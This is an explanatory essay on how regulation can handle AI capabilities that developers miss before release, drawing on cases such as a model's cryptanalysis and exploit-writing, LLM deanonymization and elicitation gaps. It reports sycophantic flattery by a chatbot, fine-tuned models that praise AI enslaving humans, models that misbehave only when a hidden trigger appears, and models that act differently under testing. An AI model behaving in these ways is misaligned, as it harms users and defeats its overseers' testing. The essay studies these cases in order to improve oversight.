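# Regulating AI Capabilities the Developer Has Not Yet Discovered

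## What an undiscovered capability is and two ways to regulate it

Companies that build advanced AI models decide whether to release them largely on the results of their own tests. An undiscovered capability is something a model can do that its developer does not know about when deciding on release. Governments have two broad ways of dealing with such capabilities. They can require each developer to manage the dangers it has identified, as most current AI rules do, or they can keep a product off the market until its producer has supplied evidence of safety, as the European Union does with industrial chemicals.

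On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, at the time its most capable model, and published an assessment of about 245 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, automate AI research, act against its operators' wishes or break into computers. Its table of contents lists three tests for the last of these dangers, Cybench, CyberGym and Firefox 147. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, which ranged from security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges to simulated multi-step attacks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it only to partner organisations, for defensive work.

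No heading in the card mentions cryptanalysis, the search for mathematical weaknesses in encryption itself. Less than four months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the same model could do it at the level of top experts. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering for use once quantum computers can break today's schemes. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. For a small version of the scheme, the new attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The model also made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees.

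Neither result endangered a system in use. The AES attack works on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, and HAWK was only a candidate that its designers have since withdrawn, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). But if the model had been able to break a cipher that banks depend on, it is hard to see which of the three named tests would have given warning.

### The terms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from very broad data, and people can then adapt it to many different tasks. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the duties the paper proposes would apply before anyone knows whether a model has such dangerous capabilities.

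Here, a capability is anything someone can get a model to do, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. By this definition, Mythos Preview presumably already had its skill at cryptanalysis in April, although Anthropic reported it only in July. Elicitation means bringing out a capability through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training.

In an internal risk assessment, a developer judges before release whether a model is safe enough. The assessment starts with risk identification, which means listing what could go wrong. Staff then test the model for the items on the list, compare the results with limits the company has set, and add safeguards or hold the model back. The later steps depend on the list, so a danger missing from it gets no test and usually no safeguard.

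A hazard is anything that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe that harm is, given who is exposed and in what circumstances. Drain cleaner is equally corrosive in a locked cupboard and on the kitchen floor, but it endangers a toddler only when it is on the floor. The ability to find holes in ciphers is a serious hazard, but the risk is small as long as the holes are in ciphers that nobody uses.

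Testing a model on its own measures something close to the hazard. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that dangerous-capability tests should also assess how the model changes a credible path to harm. It compares this path to a ladder. A would-be attacker already has some of the rungs, the model adds others, and what matters is how many are still missing. A developer can therefore know what a model can do and still miss the risk, because it has not thought of the person for whom the model supplies the last rung.

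### Four kinds of undiscovered capability

Some capabilities belong to a *known category that the developer never tested*. The encryption case seems to be one, judging by the headings of the system card, because Anthropic's list included computer attacks but not this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a clearer example of a product that tested well and then went wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The evaluations before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and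 began to withdraw it three days later. Sycophancy is something the model tends to do unasked, so it is not strictly a capability, but the gap in testing is the same.

The developer has *tested other capabilities but measured them too low*. Anthropic's work on AES shows how easily this can happen. When asked to improve on the best attacks, Mythos Preview at first would not engage with the problem, and it ended its early runs by saying that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and need a good amount of prompting. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next days the researcher sent a few more messages, mostly refusing to let it change the target or settle for simple attacks. It produced the finished attack after about a billion tokens of output (a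 token is a word or part of one). This work was not meant as a safety test, but a tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded, in good faith, that the model could not improve on the best attacks.

Other capabilities fall *in a category nobody imagined*. Good examples are necessarily scarce, because a category is no longer unimagined once someone describes it. In the usual, harmless example, a user found, years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* recounts that when two researchers asked ChatGPT simply to repeat the word, it answered with a definition of "distribute". This is a fault rather than a powerful capability, but it is hard to think of a risk assessment that would have included it. Centre for Future Generations compares testers to children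 on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are.

Once someone stumbles on a category of capability that nobody had imagined, it soon becomes known. Cryptanalysis is now a known category, and a developer that leaves it off its list today has skipped it. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), academics working with Anthropic have built a test called CryptanalysisBench, and models running on it have found a previously unknown flaw in one encryption design and an error in the published security proof of another. By 5 December 2026, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) had reported that unreleased models at two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption.

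Finally, a model can *acquire a capability after release*. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways this can happen: customers retrain the model on specialised data, users discover that it solves harder problems when asked to reason step by step, and programmers connect it to search engines or build it into larger programs. Some of these changes let the system around the model do more without altering the model itself.

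Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, show what a model can do when given a search tool and a new use. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities, had a language model summarise each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It identified 226 of them correctly, or 67%, and when it gave a name it was right nine times in ten. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much more difficult to identify. They also point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, though the agent's low price extends the risk to people who were never worth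 an investigator's time. A developer that had tested the model without web access could have missed most of this capability.

### Undiscovered and concealed

All four differ from a capability that the developer knows of and conceals. The difference is whether the developer knows of the capability, and public surprise is a poor guide to that. For example, reporters raised privacy worries about the ability of OpenAI's o3 model to work out where a photograph was taken. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) quotes the company's reply, which named "identifying locations in emergency response" among the model's uses. That suggests OpenAI already knew of the ability.

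Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether a developer has not discovered a capability or is concealing it. In November 2026, rumours spread for two weeks that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the papers Anthropic then published contained a real discovery of new methods by which a future quantum computer could attack two encryption standards, but that neither standard was under immediate threat. Developers can also have good reasons to delay disclosure. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its problem in June and the public at the end of July, which is standard good practice in computer security.

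Concealed and undiscovered capabilities need largely different remedies. Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and fines for false statements work against concealment because someone inside the company has the information and the law can discourage withholding it. These measures cannot reveal a capability that nobody has discovered. That requires rules that make someone look for it, or rules that determine what happens when nobody has looked.

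### Two kinds of rule

The first approach, a *risk-identification rule*, requires developers to manage the risks they have identified and, usually, those they could reasonably have foreseen. The EU's AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice mostly work this way, as do the safety frameworks that AI companies publish for themselves. The second approach, a *burden-shifting rule*, bars a product from the market until the producer supplies the required evidence. The leading example is REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, and the American Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has a partly similar design.

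The two approaches start from different assumptions about the product. The legal scholar Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to fix its faults so that they can. It tends to overlook the possibility that it might be better not to use the technology at all. A burden-shifting rule keeps that possibility open, at least until the evidence arrives.

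"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties, and a law can impose one without the other. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence. For example, a law might require a firm that wants to sell a weedkiller to submit a study of its effects on fish. Once the firm has submitted the study, it has met its burden, and an official who wants the weedkiller off the market has to make the case against it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince. A drug company that wants approval for a new medicine has to convince the regulator that the medicine is safe and effective, and if the regulator is still in doubt after reading all the evidence, it refuses approval.

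If a model has a dangerous capability that nobody inside or outside the company suspects, the developer can lawfully sell it under a risk-identification rule, because no identified risk triggers the developer's duties. The words "reasonably foreseen" help somewhat, but only where the category of risk was already known. For example, a regulator could say that a company whose staff had been discussing sycophancy ought to have tested for it. The rule also gives developers an incentive to look less hard, since those that find fewer risks have fewer to manage.

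If the law shifts the burden of production, the developer can't sell the same model until it submits the required test results, so it no longer benefits from not looking. But after the tests, the model goes on sale with its undiscovered capability unless one of them happens to cover it. A regulator is no better able than a company to require a test for a capability no one has thought of.

Ignorance about a model's capabilities counts against release only under a burden of persuasion, which requires someone to decide how much doubt to tolerate. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of a model that does not lie in any of a hundred tests for lying. If the tests were a fair sample of some range of situations, one can say with 95% confidence that the model lies in fewer than about 3% of them, but one can conclude nothing about other situations. A regulator who insisted on proof that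 a model has no dangerous capabilities would never approve one, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and the approved model may still have a capability that nobody imagined.

Keeping a model off the market also delays the discovery of its capabilities, because users are very good at finding them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that some of what a model can do comes to light only after a million people have it, and ChatGPT reached its first million users in five days. Delay also protects the people those users might have harmed, so how much the lost discovery matters depends on whether the harm could be reversed. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, but nobody can undo the theft of a key or the exposure of someone's identity. Under either kind of rule, a decision made at release comes too early to address capabilities the model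 acquires later, so the law would need duties that continue after the sale.

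## How capabilities escape a developer's tests

Developers of language models train a model towards a general goal, and the model picks up particular skills along the way. They have no list of these skills in advance, so they have to find out afterwards which ones the model has. A firm that writes accounting software, by contrast, decides what each part of the program should do, so it can list the program's functions before anyone tests it.

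### Skills as by-products of training

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in a vast amount of text. For each prediction, the training software calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

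A language model can learn arithmetic without its developer setting out to teach it. The training text contains sums, and a model that can add predicts the digits after an equals sign better than one that can't, so training a model to predict the text tends to produce some ability to add. The same goes for Persian grammar or chess notation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that the tasks people later give a model are not explicitly part of pre-training. Probably nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do.

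Later stages of training reward narrower skills, such as following instructions or writing code that works, but even these are broad. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. It attributes the model's hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders can't check this against the training data, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out plenty of security material among the ordinary code. But if the account is right, Anthropic could hardly have kept the model from learning to hack without making it a worse programmer.

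### The dispute over emergent abilities

By-product capabilities would be less of a problem if they grew steadily with model size, because a developer could then test small models and extrapolate. Researchers have found that average loss falls smoothly over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, but Wei and colleagues collected examples of particular skills that do not improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

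One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Another example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. That was a sensible explanation, but it turned out to be wrong when Google beat chance by scaling the same general design up to 540 billion parameters.

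Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* digits. If errors in different digits are independent (the paper concedes that they aren't quite), the chance of a completely correct answer is *p* to the power *L*, while the expected number of wrong digits is *L*(1 − *p*). For a five-digit answer this gives:

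| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

As the model improves, the right-hand column falls in a straight line, while the middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although the underlying skill is the same.

When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits in GPT-3's sums, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model's top choice is the correct option.

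Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, but they thought this did not fully explain the jumps in performance, and later evidence supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. The choice of metric probably explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all.

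For someone worried about harm, it may not matter much who is right, because many kinds of harm are themselves all-or-nothing. An attack might take 20 steps and fail if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about one time in eight, and at 99% it completes it about four times in five. The model could improve smoothly at each step and the danger would still rise quickly. Finer scoring could give a developer warning, but only on a task somebody has already thought to score.

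Two recent forecasting methods have the same limitation. Both work from scores on existing tests, so neither can predict a skill that has no test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many openly available models and used it to predict their accuracy on 66 tasks. Accuracy rises with scale on some of these tasks and levels off or falls on others, which makes it harder to predict, but the network was off by an average of only 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper end of what models with a given amount of pre-training compute reach after further training, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know.

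### Why a low score is a lower bound

A test's result depends on the model, but also on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation the tester allows. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the tester did not bring it out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls a developer's evaluation a lower bound on the model's capabilities, which a third party with better tools, more computing power or a different hunch about the model can exceed.

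The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the capabilities a test brings out and those that better elicitation would bring out. This gap can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on certain tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

The most careful recent measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, took up to 12 models and tested them on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, without altering the models. They raised the number of tokens a model could use on each task, had it summarise its earlier work when the session grew too long, and let it submit new answers after the first. On five of the benchmarks they compared the results with those at the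 budgets that published evaluations normally use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
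| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, performance barely improved even with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

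On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the model was told whether each earlier answer was correct. Hackers get this feedback automatically, because an attack either works or it doesn't, so allowing it is realistic in a test of hacking even though it looks like cheating in an exam. AISI finds that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, as in coding and hacking, so a test that uses little computation is likely to understate those skills more than most.

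AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget per task went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With the same increase, the horizon of the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI allowed at most 100 million, a tenth of what Mythos Preview used on its AES attack.

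A test can also be too easy to show the limit of a capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its set of shorter hacking tasks contained only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. This shows the model can do eight-hour tasks but gives little evidence of whether it can do forty-hour ones.

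Sometimes people get a slightly different version of a model from the one that was tested. AISI first tested Mythos Preview on an early checkpoint, a version saved during development. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic's partners received the later checkpoint on 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so for a while the published government test results were for a weaker model than the one in use. Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

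A low score does not always hide a great ability. If the lower-bound argument were used to explain away every failure as poor elicitation, testing would be pointless. The budget curves offer a partial check. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was for all ten models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the test stopped too soon. If it levelled off well before then, as on HealthBench, that is some evidence of a real limit, at least with those tools and that way of prompting. But the same HealthBench scores rose by 14 points when models could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best one. A developer can allow for abilities it has missed by setting its limits below the level it fears, as with the safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice, but it has to guess how large a margin it needs.

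### Hacking skills in Claude Mythos Preview

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do damage. In March 2026 Anthropic described its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues give the figures behind that judgement. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web programs, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got most of the way to one in 29 more attempts.

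In another test, the team gives each model about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash it can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the team was most worried that the model could both produce the components of an attack and join them into a complete one. Small gains on each step of such a task add up quickly.

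Getting Mythos Preview to find and exploit security vulnerabilities took little skill. The prompt was a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability, and Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. Finding a hard enough test was more difficult. The model had scored close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks, so the researchers had it look for unknown flaws in real software. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

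Anthropic began wide internal use of an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of testing before the announcement on 7 April. Much of that testing therefore probably took place after staff had started using the model. Anthropic did not base its decision to withhold the model on its safety framework.

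Anthropic found the exploit-writing skill before deciding on release, so it was not strictly an undiscovered capability. Of the four kinds, it is closest to a capability that the developer measures too low, which is what would have happened if Anthropic had run only its usual benchmarks.

Earlier models may have had an undiscovered skill at finding software flaws. After Mythos Preview launched, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a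 flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a million lines of code, so this doesn't settle whether earlier models could have found them. But in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If the older models were that good, companies had been selling them for months without anyone knowing how much they could find.

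### Emergent misalignment

The other well-documented surprise came from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Customers often do this to adapt a model to their work. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its behavior also changed outside coding. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice in response to harmless questions. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure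 was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests became more compliant but not broadly malicious. The researchers concluded that the cause may be the intention the examples suggest, since a programmer who quietly gives someone dangerous code looks malicious, unlike a teacher who provides it on request.

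Some versions would have been very hard to catch. The researchers trained one kind of model that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the user's message, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Other models gave misaligned answers when they had to write in the format of a Python program, which was closer to their training examples. A tester who asked them only ordinary questions would have recorded a misalignment score of zero.

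Later research confirms the effect but suggests it is less general. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 openly available models and found it consistently in only two, mostly among the largest, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as much more brittle than earlier work implied. The length of the responses in the training data largely determined whether a handful of good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once. The measured rate also changes considerably when a different judge scores the same answers, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

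Researchers disagree about how easy this misalignment is to prevent. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping the fine-tuning early would work, because the bad behaviour and the coding skill did not develop in clearly separate stages. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping early avoided the problem completely in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. The exception was training on reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task.

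Emergent misalignment, like sycophancy, is a tendency rather than a capability. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts how researchers found it by accident. At the time, nobody had imagined such a category. Now that the category is known, a developer that lets customers fine-tune its models has to expect that some of those models will acquire the tendency after release.

### Could anyone have predicted these cases?

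Some people think that surprises like these are rarer than they seem. They argue that most capabilities improve smoothly and that someone usually predicts them, so a developer that is surprised has not been paying attention. Schaeffer and colleagues' results support the claim that improvement is smooth, and the error of two percentage points in forecasts of known tasks supports the claim that someone usually predicts it.

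Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was fairly predictable. Researchers expected models to get better at hacking, and both Anthropic and AISI had been measuring it for years. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and found that scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the line would have predicted a model this good in about November 2026. That forecast is reasonably close, but a seven-month error could leave a developer without adequate safeguards when the capability arrives.

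AISI's estimates show how hard it is to predict when dangerous models will arrive. In November 2025 it thought the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend by a wide margin. The elicitation gap is part of the problem. For models of the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, so a forecaster who relies on tests with small token budgets will expect dangerous models too late.

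The ability to find vulnerabilities was harder to predict from benchmark trends. The best models already score near the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI knows of for finding flaws in source code, so there was no good trend to extrapolate. The fact that someone predicted a capability also helps little, because with enough forecasters, someone will have predicted almost anything, and the developer needs to know beforehand whom to believe.

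Emergent misalignment is the hardest case for the view that capabilities grow smoothly. AI safety experts failed to predict it in a preregistered survey, according to a secondary account, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026). The effect may well grow with ability, since Betley and colleagues found almost none of it in weaker recent models and the most in GPT-4.1. But nobody could have plotted that trend before researchers found the effect by accident, because nobody was asking models that had learned to write bad code what they thought about humans.

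## Rules that require developers to identify risks

A rule requiring developers to identify risks helps with an undiscovered capability only if it makes someone look where that capability would appear. The most detailed rule of this kind is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The Code accompanies the AI Act, which places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The chapter sets out these duties in ten commitments, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta refused.

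### One model's path through the Code of Practice

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model as good at cryptanalysis as Mythos Preview, and nobody at the company knows about this skill.

Under Measure 2.1, the company first lists risks. Every signatory must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The company identifies other risks itself under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, privacy, democratic processes and non-human welfare. The company then removes any risk that isn't systemic. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and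 can spread at scale.

A company that took the examples seriously would probably have considered the risk of AI agents unmasking anonymous forum users, because the examples include privacy. It could then have excluded this risk on the grounds that a skilled investigator can do the same without an advanced model. The broad headings help only if staff can think of specific risks to put under them.

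Breaking a bank's cipher would count as cyber offence, which is on the list of risks from the start, but the list does not include the capability itself. The Code's examples of how a model might help attackers are finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, running attacks and scaling them up, and these do not mention the mathematics of encryption.

The analysis stops covering the capability when the company writes scenarios under Measure 2.2, which describe how a listed risk might turn into harm. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios and lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. Staff who think of cyberattacks as break-ins through faulty software will write scenarios about break-ins, such as a criminal gang using the model to find an unpatched flaw at a power company. If nobody has considered that the model might find a weakness in the cipher itself, no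 scenario will include it.

Commitment 3 requires the company to analyse each risk it has identified. It must gather general information from sources such as research papers and expert interviews, test the model, trace how the model could lead to the harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Because the analysis has to build on the scenarios, anything missing from them will also be missing from the estimate. The tests must be at least state of the art, but even a state-of-the-art test of exploit-writing does not measure other capabilities.

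Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour instead of measuring a capability named in advance. This is the Code's most direct provision for undiscovered capabilities, and it may be enough here, since a tester free to explore cyber offence might well try the model on a cipher. The tester would need to persist, because Mythos Preview at first gave up on AES. But the requirement is part of the analysis of risks already on the list. Its stated purpose is "to improve the understanding of the systemic risk", in the singular, so the company does open-ended testing for each listed risk, such as cyber offence or manipulation. If a capability belongs to none of the listed risks, Measure 3.2 does not require anyone to look for it.

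Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it defines risk tiers, mainly by what the model can do. A tier might begin where a model can complete attacks that would take an expert ten hours. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company applies them with a safety margin that must allow for poor elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail.

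Even for a listed risk, the margin can be too small. Suppose the company fears ten-hour attacks and sets its limit at five hours to be safe. If its model performed like the best ones in the AI Security Institute's tests, a test with a small token budget would measure its capability at 2 hours instead of 14, and the company would conclude that the model was comfortably below the limit. The cryptanalysis skill has no tier, so the company cannot apply a margin to it.

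The Code also requires the *overall* systemic risk to be acceptable, which could be read as requiring some allowance for risks that nobody has identified. A cautious company might make one, but the chapter gives no method for estimating it, and the company only has to consider information from the risk identification and analysis it has already done.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the whole process. In this example, the company finds the risks acceptable and sends a report with its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company has followed every step and releases the model without needing approval, even though the model can still break ciphers.

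A shortcut in the Code can make it even easier to miss an undiscovered capability. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one if it foresees no materially different scenario, the new model scores no higher on a set of light benchmarks, and no known difference between the two is likely to raise the risk. The company is then exempt from some duties, including giving independent evaluators free access to the model. All of these conditions depend on what the company knows or has a test for. The existing model may even have gone on sale before the Code appeared and never gone through the process.

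### How a missed capability can get back onto the list

Companies compile the list repeatedly, and each time Measure 2.1 requires them to consider incidents, near misses, information from monitoring after release and anything relevant that the AI Office passes on. The requirement covers similar models as well as the company's own, so one developer's discovery should end up on every signatory's list. After Anthropic published its results on encryption in July 2026, a signatory would have struggled to defend leaving cryptanalysis out of its next assessment.

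This feedback is probably the Code's best protection against capabilities of a kind nobody imagined. But someone has to discover the capability first, by which time the model is already on sale, and that person may be a criminal who has no reason to report it.

The Code also requires repeated testing. Each company sets trigger points, such as a certain amount of time or training compute, or an increase in the number of users with access, and runs lighter tests at each one. If the results are worrying, it has to assess the model more broadly or deeply. A company must also update its report to the AI Office when the model gains tools or more computation, when people start using it in materially different ways, or when better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

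Repeated tests are good at catching growth in a known capability, such as hacking. They also help catch capabilities that a model gains after release, at least when the developer itself adds the tools or computation that produce them. They help less with a capability that has no test. The lighter tests can be fully automated, and repeating an automated hacking test will not reveal that a model is good at cryptanalysis.

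Recital (g) of the Code invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. It applies the principle particularly to systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. The recital concludes only that companies should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. On a strong reading, the principle would require a company to hold back a model if it did not know what the model could do. Extrapolation would have helped with Mythos Preview's exploit-writing but not with emergent misalignment. Recitals also guide how people interpret the commitments and do not impose duties of their own.

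### What the law treats as foreseeable

The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The legal duties come from statutes, and most of those duties depend on some version of the word "foreseeable". Lawyers generally treat this as an objective standard that covers what a competent developer would have foreseen, so a company cannot escape its duties by not thinking about a risk. Sycophancy, which OpenAI's staff had been discussing, would probably have met the standard, but emergent misalignment probably would not have until researchers published their results.

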